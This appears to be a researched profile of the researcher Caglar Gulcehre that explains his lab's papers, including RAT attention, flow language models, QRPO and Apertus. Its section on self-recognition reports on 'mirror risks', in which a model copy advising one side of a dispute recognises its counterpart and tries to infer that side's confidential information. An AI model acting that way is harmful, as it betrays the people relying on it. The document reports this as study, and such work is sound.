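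*Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (Deschenaux and Gulcehre, 2026), in the version available in October 2026, lists a newer affiliation for Gulcehre, Microsoft AI, alongside EPFL. *RAT+* (Wei and Gulcehre, 2026), a paper for that year's ICML conference, lists only the CLAIRE lab at EPFL. No start date or description of the Microsoft role could be found.

His exact status at EPFL is also unclear. In December 2025, the university's staff page still gave his title as tenure-track assistant professor and listed the CLAIRE lab and an office. The November 2026 entry shows no title and places him only in the teaching unit of a doctoral programme. This does not establish that he has left, since the newer entry still lists seven current doctoral students under his name and he gives EPFL as an affiliation alongside Microsoft AI.

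### Recurrence within chunks, attention between them

Much of the lab's work on architecture aims to reduce the computation needed to train and run language models. Wei's first papers with Gulcehre dealt with the feedforward layers of a Transformer, which process each token separately and account for much of its computation. In *Building on Efficient Foundations* (2024), Wei, Moalla, Pascanu and Gulcehre replaced the large weight matrices in these layers with smaller or sparser ones. For example, a matrix that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights, while two matrices that reduce the 1,000 numbers to 100 and then expand them back to 1,000 have 200,000 in total. Such layers train poorly from scratch, so the researchers developed a training procedure for them. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, wide networks with these layers had lower error and fewer parameters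 than ordinary networks trained with the same amount of computation.

Wei then turned to attention. For every token, a Transformer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. While generating text, it stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token and limits how many texts one chip can generate at once.

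Griffin reduced this cost by using attention only for recent text and recurrence for everything earlier. *RAT* (Wei, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) reversed this arrangement, using recurrence within short chunks of text and attention between chunks. Pascanu, still at Google DeepMind, was third of the four authors and Gulcehre was last.

Within a chunk, the model keeps a running summary of the keys $k$ and values $v$:

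$$\tilde{k}_l = g_l \odot \tilde{k}_{l-1} + (1 - g_l) \odot k_l$$

$$\tilde{v}_l = g_l \odot \tilde{v}_{l-1} + (1 - g_l) \odot v_l$$

Here $l$ is the position in the chunk, and the input-dependent gate $g_l$ sets how much of the old summary to keep. The recurrence restarts in every chunk. Each token then attends to the final summary of every earlier chunk and to the running summary of its own chunk.

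With chunks of four tokens, the model compares token 11's query with three keys, one each for tokens 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and 9 to 11. Ordinary attention would use eleven keys. With chunks of 16, token 4,096 uses 256 keys instead of 4,096, and the cache is 16 times smaller. Chunks of one token give something close to ordinary attention, and a single chunk covering the whole text gives a plain recurrent network. The set of summaries grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network's memory has a fixed size.

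With chunks of 16, a single RAT layer trained slightly more slowly than an attention layer on sequences of 4,096 tokens, but about twice as fast at 16,000 and seven times as fast at 100,000. It was nine times as fast when generating text at position 4,096. In a full model, the smaller cache also lets a chip process more texts at once.

To measure the loss in accuracy, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They also tested hybrids in which every other layer uses local attention, restricted to the last 1,024 tokens. The table shows speed in tokens per second and average scores on four kinds of task (higher is better).

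| Model | Speed | Common sense | Questions on one document | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3,052 | 56.9 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| RAT | 31,170 | 56.7 | 19.6 | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| Attention + local | 4,605 | 57.1 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| RAT + local | 13,582 | 58.0 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 28.2 |

RAT alone was ten times as fast as attention and about as accurate, except at completing code, where it scored 6.5 points lower. With local attention added, it scored higher than ordinary attention at completing code and was still over four times as fast. The common-sense tests use texts of at most about 300 tokens, so they reveal little about long-range memory, and even a plain recurrent network came within about two points of attention on them. The other three columns involve long texts, but all the models scored low because they had no training in following instructions, so small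 differences in those columns mean little.

In retrieval tests, which were more revealing, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a long text and reproduce it exactly, after some training on the format. RAT nearly matched attention on several versions. On the hardest, which uses long random identifiers, attention scored 95.2 per cent and RAT 82.6. RAT's score fell to 1 per cent with chunks of 64 tokens, and a recurrent network scored zero. Summarising several tokens together seems to lose details needed for an exact copy.

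In one test, however, RAT's summaries seemed to help. The researchers trained the models to answer questions about stories, first from a plot summary alone and then from the plot summary followed by the story itself, cut to fit the model's limit. Adding this mostly irrelevant text lowered the attention model's score from 61.3 to 33.0 and RAT's from 60.8 to 43.5. Wei and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text distracts the attention model more easily, but they did not test this directly.

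### Training once and choosing the speed later

A developer who uses RAT has to choose the chunk size before training, so a model with chunks of 16 can't easily switch to chunks of 4 for a task that needs more precision. RAT+ removes this restriction. Wei and Gulcehre train one model with full attention, then make the attention sparser after training by a factor they call the dilation. At a dilation of 16, attention uses only every sixteenth stored key-value pair, plus the current one.

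Doing this to an ordinary Transformer makes its predictions much worse, because the model loses most of the information in the tokens it skips. The researchers measured this in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among (lower is better). At a dilation of 16, an ordinary model's perplexity rose from 7.44 to 87.9, even after a billion tokens of further training. For RAT+, whose recurrence carries information from the skipped tokens into the ones that remain, it rose only from 7.40 to 7.52.

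Making this work took two changes to RAT:

- The recurrence runs through the whole text without restarting. In RAT, summaries near the start of a chunk look different from later ones, and a model trained on long chunks copes badly when all its chunks become short.
- Each batch of training text goes through the model both with full attention and at a dilation of 64. With full attention alone, every token is already within reach, so training does not push the recurrence to carry information far.

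The second change increases the compute needed for training, and the model still needs the billion tokens of adaptation before it can use thinned attention well. In return, a developer can choose between speed and accuracy without training a separate model for each setting. The table shows how this choice affects average scores for models of two sizes.

| Parameters | Test | Full attention | Dilation 16 | Dilation 64 |
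|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Common sense | 59.2 | 58.1 | 57.5 |
| 1.5 billion | Long texts | 19.4 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| 7.6 billion | Common sense | 64.4 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| 7.6 billion | Long texts | 20.8 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 7.6 billion | Retrieval among several items | 99.8 | 90.5 | 79.1 |

At a dilation of 64, the larger model loses only about one point on the common-sense and long-text tests, which Wei and Gulcehre emphasise, but more than 20 points on retrieval among several items. The limitation found in RAT therefore remains when a task depends on exact details. The larger model did better at a dilation of 16 with full attention to the last 256 tokens, scoring 93.9 on retrieval and slightly exceeding full attention on the other two tests. This setting still cuts the computation for attention and the size of the cache by a factor of eight.

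At a context of about 16,000 tokens, the larger model could generate over 40 times as many tokens per second with a dilation of 64 as with standard attention. The RAT+ experiments also included larger models than the original RAT experiments, which stopped at 1.3 billion parameters.

### Generating text by moving points on a sphere

RAT and RAT+ generate text one token at a time. Deschenaux and Gulcehre have worked on diffusion language models, which turn noise into text over several steps and revise many positions at once. Their paper *Beyond Autoregression* (2025) describes a way to train such a model to do in a few steps what previously took many.

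Most diffusion language models choose the token at each position independently within a step, so tokens generated in parallel may not fit together. Suppose two blanks in a sentence should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that fills both blanks in one step gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and does the same for "York" and "Angeles", so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". A model that writes from left to right avoids this because it chooses the second word based on the first.

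A flow language model starts with a vector of random noise at each position, moves all the vectors together in small steps towards the vectors of real tokens, and picks the tokens only at the end. Earlier versions gave each token a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Large models use vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, so these vectors require a lot of computing resources. They also place all tokens at the same distance from one another, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday".

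Deschenaux and Gulcehre instead give each token a much shorter vector of length one, which the model learns. These vectors lie on a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere in hundreds of dimensions. To create a training example, the researchers start from a random point $z_0$ and move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the sphere to the token's vector $e$:

$$z_\alpha = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\omega)}{\sin\omega}\, z_0 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\omega)}{\sin\omega}\, e$$

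where $\omega$ is the angle between the two. On an ordinary circle, with the random point at 90 degrees and the token at 0, a fraction of one third gives a point at 60 degrees. The network sees such points for a whole text and learns to predict the original tokens.

To generate text, the model starts from random points and predicts a probability for every token at each position. It then averages the directions towards all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a point is at 60 degrees, and the network gives a probability of 0.75 to a token at 0 degrees and 0.25 to one at 100. The average is 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × 40 = −35 degrees, and the point moves a fraction of that angle before the network predicts again. Averaging can move the point to a part of the sphere with no suitable token, so the researchers also tried "top-1" decoding, in which the point moves only towards the most probable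 token, here by a fraction of −60 degrees.

High dimensions cause a further problem, because a noisy point becomes easy to identify very early. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with vectors of $d$ numbers, Deschenaux and Gulcehre estimate that the correct token is the nearest one with probability $1 - \delta$ once $\alpha$ reaches

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2(V-1)/\delta)}{d}}$$

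With 50,000 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and a probability of 99 per cent, this happens just 13 per cent of the way from noise to token. The network would learn little from the remaining 87 per cent, so the researchers train it only on the noisier part. The formula assumes that token vectors are spread at random, which is not exactly true of learned vectors, but the limit it gives worked about as well as the best one the researchers found by trial and error.

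They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Earlier flow models had matched other language models on the usual automatic measure of how plausible text looks, but they solved less than 1 per cent of these problems. The new model solved about 12 per cent with the averaged direction and 18 per cent with top-1 decoding. That matched MDLM and Duo, two leading diffusion models, at the standard sampling temperature. With 16 or fewer steps, the new model beat both even without top-1 decoding.

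The temperature controls how strongly a model favours probable tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at the standard temperature of 1, those become about 98 and 2 per cent at 0.1. The lower setting usually helps in maths, where a single wrong token can spoil an answer. At 0.1, MDLM and Duo solved 33 to 36 per cent of the problems, about twice as many as the new model. A lower temperature cannot improve top-1 decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The hyperspherical model is a large advance on earlier flow models, but it remains well behind MDLM and Duo at the lower temperature. Large commercial models solve nearly all GSM8K problems, and the test is useful here only for comparing small models trained in similar ways.

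### Searching for algorithms

Surina uses language models to discover algorithms, one of the scientific applications that interest Gulcehre. In evolutionary search, a language model writes many short programs for a problem, and a computer runs and scores them. The best programs go back into the model's prompt as examples for the next round. Other groups had already found new algorithms this way, but their language model stayed the same throughout the search. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model on the results with reinforcement learning, so that it gets better at proposing programs as the search goes on. Viazovska and Abbe were co-authors, and Gulcehre was the last author.

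The researchers used three standard problems. In bin packing, a program has to fit items into as few containers as possible. In the travelling salesman problem, it looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the flatpack problem, it has to fit shapes together on a grid.

In a small bin-packing example, items of size 5, 4, 6 and 5 arrive in that order, and each container holds 10. A program that puts each item into the first container with enough room uses three containers, because 5 and 4 share one and the 6 and the last 5 each take another. A program that first sorts the items from largest to smallest uses only two, with 6 and 4 in one and both 5s in the other. The second program gets a better score, and training makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

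On all three problems, the combination found better algorithms more efficiently than evolutionary search with a fixed model. Like ReST, it trains a model on its own scored output, but the score comes from running a program rather than from a reward model's estimate. This makes the feedback more dependable but limits the method to problems where a computer can measure success.

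## Work and stated views on alignment and reliability since 2023

At EPFL, Gulcehre's group has studied how models learn from rewards and how far people can rely on the results. One of its early papers was about PPO, the online method he and his co-authors had compared with ReST at DeepMind.

### Why PPO agents can collapse

PPO trains an agent in rounds. In each round, the agent acts under its current policy, and training then makes several passes over the recorded actions, raising the probability of those that turned out better than expected and lowering that of the others. To keep the policy from changing too much in one round, PPO limits the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. If the limit is a 20 per cent change, a good action that starts at a probability of 0.5 no longer contributes to updates once it reaches 0.6.

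Some agents nevertheless get steadily better and then lose nearly everything they have learned. Skander Moalla led a study of this problem, *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024), and Gulcehre was the last of its five authors. The team looked for the cause in the agent's features, which are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The final layer uses these to compute the action probabilities. The team measured the features' rank, here the number of independent directions that account for 99 per cent of their variation across situations. An agent whose features have a very low rank can barely tell situations apart.

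The researchers trained agents on six Atari games and four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained each robot with two kinds of network unit, which made eight robot tasks. The rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot tasks, and performance collapsed in three of the games and for three of the four robots. Extra passes over each batch of data made the collapse happen sooner. In a fully collapsed agent, the units of the last hidden layer no longer responded to the input, so the agent chose actions with the same probabilities in every situation.

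PPO's limit should prevent such a drastic change, but it only stops updates from the situation where the limit has been reached. Suppose a single feature still works, with a value of 1 in situation X and 0.5 in situation Y. The agent has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the first one turned out well in both situations. Training raises that action's probability, which reaches the limit of 0.6 in X when it is still 0.55 in Y. X's updates then stop, but Y's continue, and because they act through the same feature, they keep raising the probability in X. By the time the probability in Y reaches 0.6, it is 0.69 in X. In a healthy network, different situations activate different features, so their updates interfere much less.

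The measurements fit this explanation. Probability ratios went far outside the limit around the collapse, but Moalla and colleagues found no clear link between rank and the size of the violations in high-rank networks. Collapsed networks also became worse at learning new targets, which helps explain why they did not recover.

As a remedy, the team added a penalty on changes in the features themselves:

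$$\sum_t \big\lVert \phi_\theta(S_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(S_t) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the input to the last hidden layer's units in situation $S_t$, under the new policy and the old one. With this penalty, the agents no longer collapsed in two Atari games where they had before, and their probability ratios exceeded the limit by less. Sharing layers between the policy and the value network also helped in those two games, but it made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare.

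The study used small networks of a standard design, none of them Transformers, so it is not evidence that language models trained with PPO collapse in the same way. It does give people who train such models a reason to monitor the features.

### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

PPO constantly needs new outputs, and generating them with a large language model takes a lot of computation. Simon Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) proposed QRPO, which can learn from a fixed set of scored outputs, in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. Matrenok and Moalla contributed equally.

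The starting point is the usual goal of RLHF, to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference policy. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward, KL measures the drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Mathematicians have long known the solution:

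$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each output is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

One could train a model directly towards these probabilities if $Z(x)$ were known, but $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Sampling does not help much to estimate it, because very rare outputs with very high rewards dominate the sum. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$.

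Pairwise methods avoid the problem by comparing two outputs for the same prompt. Taking logarithms of the solution and subtracting one output's equation from the other's gives

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

and $Z(x)$ has cancelled out. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, uses only the information that one output is better. REBEL also uses the size of the difference in reward. The drawback is that a pair shows nothing about how good its members are. If both outputs are excellent, training may still push the second one down. It can even lower the probability of both, as long as the gap between them widens, and the lost probability then goes to texts that nobody has scored.

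QRPO keeps $Z(x)$ and changes the reward so that the constant becomes easy to calculate. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's outputs for that prompt that score no higher. An output that matches or beats three quarters of them gets 0.75. Whatever the original rewards looked like, the quantiles of the reference policy's own outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that ties are rare. The sum then becomes a simple integral:

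$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is $e - 1$, or about 1.718. For an output at quantile 0.75, the best policy multiplies the old probability by $e^{0.75}/1.718 = 2.117/1.718$, or about 1.23. The output should become 23 per cent more likely. In practice Matrenok and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, which rewards only the best outputs, as these target ratios show:

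| Quantile of the output | Ratio at β = 1 | Ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 6.07 |
| 1.00 | 1.58 | 10.0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, an output has to be above quantile 0.77 before training makes it more likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, the threshold is about 0.95.

Training minimises the squared difference between the target and the model's current log-ratio:

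$$\left(R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $R_q$ is the quantile and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. Before training starts, the reference policy writes between 1 and 20 outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them to provide the quantiles. The training outputs can come from any source. ReST throws away outputs below its threshold, whereas QRPO also learns from poor ones by making them less likely.

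The researchers compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a pairwise method that corrects for length. They trained 225 models with each method, starting from versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, on two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. The first four rows of the table give win percentages on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. These percentages are adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. The last row gives the percentage of test cases passed on LeetCode programming problems.

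| Model and data | Before | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 20.9 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row. Its lead is clear with Llama but almost disappears with Mistral.

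The reason QRPO did well is less clear. The argument for it is that absolute scores carry more information than comparisons, but that extra information can't explain its result on Magpie-Air. The best QRPO models there used a single reference output per prompt, so the quantile could only be 0 or 1, which amounts to comparing the training output with one output of the reference policy.

The paper also reports less length bias with QRPO than with DPO and SimPO. In Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers tended to have a higher implied reward under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. QRPO can still produce long answers. With Llama on UltraFeedback, adjusting for length cut its win rate from 65.6 to 49.8 per cent, which suggests that the judge had favoured it partly for long answers.

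The experiments did not include PPO or GRPO, so they do not show whether QRPO can replace online training. Quantiles also become less informative as the model improves, because nearly everything it writes then beats the reference outputs. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy periodically.

### Apertus

The first version of Apertus, a family of open language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, used QRPO. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The project published the weights, training data and code.

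The report lists Gulcehre as one of twelve advisers. Antoine Bosselut, Martin Jaggi and Imanol Schlag led the project. Two of Gulcehre's co-authors on QRPO worked on post-training, Moalla as a member of the core team and Matrenok as a contributor.

The team tested QRPO against DPO before choosing it. They did about equally well on the smaller model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. This is useful evidence from outside the original experiments, which stopped at 8 billion parameters, but it is not fully independent because some people worked on both projects. The team also divided the penalty strength by the length of each answer, which improved both methods' results.

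An existing reward model scored the answers to most prompts. For controversial subjects, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rate answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it. One article requires that humans keep ultimate control and rules out self-preservation and power-seeking by the AI. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and an average of 97 per cent of non-neutral responses agreed with its articles. However, broad principles such as preventing harm are easy to agree with, and the team did not ask respondents whether the model's answers followed them.

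For this part of the work, Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, a 2024 paper that Gulcehre wrote with Dominik Stammbach, Elliott Ash and others.

The next version switched to other methods. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an alignment stage based on DPO, mostly in an online form in which the current model keeps generating new answers for a judge to score. The smaller model then goes through a further stage based on the charter. Gulcehre is no longer listed as an adviser, though Matrenok is still a contributor.

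One of the new experiments is relevant to a question the QRPO paper left open. Offline DPO barely changed an 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test, from 80.2 to 80.0, while online DPO raised the same model's score to 86.1. If QRPO behaves like DPO in this respect, training with it only on stored outputs gives up part of the possible gain.

### Whether models recognise their own text

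Apertus is one of many projects that use a language model to judge the output of other models. A model that could recognise its own writing might favour it. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) also describe what they call mirror risks. For example, if two parties to a legal dispute were each advised by a copy of the same model, a copy that recognised the other could simulate its next moves or try to infer its confidential information.

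Tim Davidson led the study, and Gulcehre was last of six authors. They adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers, and tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3:

1. Each model wrote 500 questions whose answers should help it recognise itself.
2. All ten models answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker.
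3. Each model saw a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had written. Each model made over 45,000 such choices.

No model recognised its own answers consistently. In general, models picked the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

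Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were picking the answer that seemed best. They suggest that preference training may be the reason, because it teaches a model to produce whatever its reward model ranks highest, and so to treat the best answer as its own. They did not test this idea and had no objective measure of answer quality.

Some results do not fully fit it. Llama 3 70B often opens with a compliment or enthusiasm, which made its answers easier to identify. When answers were limited to 100 words, it picked its own 80 per cent of the time if they opened this way, but still did so 67 per cent of the time if they had neither such an opening nor a refusal. In the same year, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues did find self-recognition when they tested models on summaries, so the task seems to matter. All ten models are also now several generations old.

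The study also found that many of the models favoured an answer because of its position, which is a problem for anyone who uses models as judges. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro was unbiased between two answers but favoured the last of three or five. Longer answers made the bias stronger in the models the researchers examined in detail, so a correction measured on one set-up may not work on another.

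### Checking facts and stating them

A model that judges answers better than it writes them can help train itself, and much recent work on self-improvement depends on this gap between judging and writing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the gap arises for simple facts. For example, a model may correctly confirm that Paris is the capital of France but give the wrong answer when asked to name the capital.

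Researchers rarely know how often a model has seen a real fact in training, so the team invented 150 facts. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten wordings of each fact, using one small and one larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements. The team tested whether each model could supply an answer, confirm a correct one and reject a false one.

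All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For most, the gap closed with more training, but for the smallest Phi-4 model it never fully closed. The training error fell smoothly throughout, so a developer tracking only that error would miss the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original ones dropped sharply, while the ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off.

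Next, the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the cure, a model now gave the new one, but it still answered yes when asked whether the old cure was correct, as it did for the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The new training text contains no statement that the old answer is wrong, and real news often lacks one too.

The team then looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a false one 88 per cent of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, using the model to check both claims picks the right person in about 70 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and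 the wrong person in about 2 per cent. In the remaining cases, the model accepts both claims or neither.

The models also had trouble with facts that change over time. When asked which song held a given place in the American charts in a particular week, they were less likely to reject the song from a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. More time to reason did not close the gap between stating facts and verifying them.

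The evidence from the open models is stronger because the researchers controlled what they showed those models. With the commercial models, they could only assume that recent events and popular subjects had appeared more often in the training data. The controlled experiments, however, added facts to already trained models using short, clear sentences, and learning during pre-training may work differently. Davidson and colleagues also did not test models that look facts up in outside sources, and such models could avoid some of these errors.

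### Public statements

Gulcehre has said little in his own name about alignment or reliability. On his website he mentions alignment, safety and learning from imperfect feedback only as research topics, and takes no position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should respond.

Searches for interviews, lectures and signed statements found no extended comment from him on catastrophic risk or regulation. Some of his papers contain warnings, such as the one about copies of a model advising both sides of a dispute, but he made those warnings jointly with his co-authors. The rules on human control come from the Apertus project's charter, and his listing as an adviser does not show what he thinks of them.
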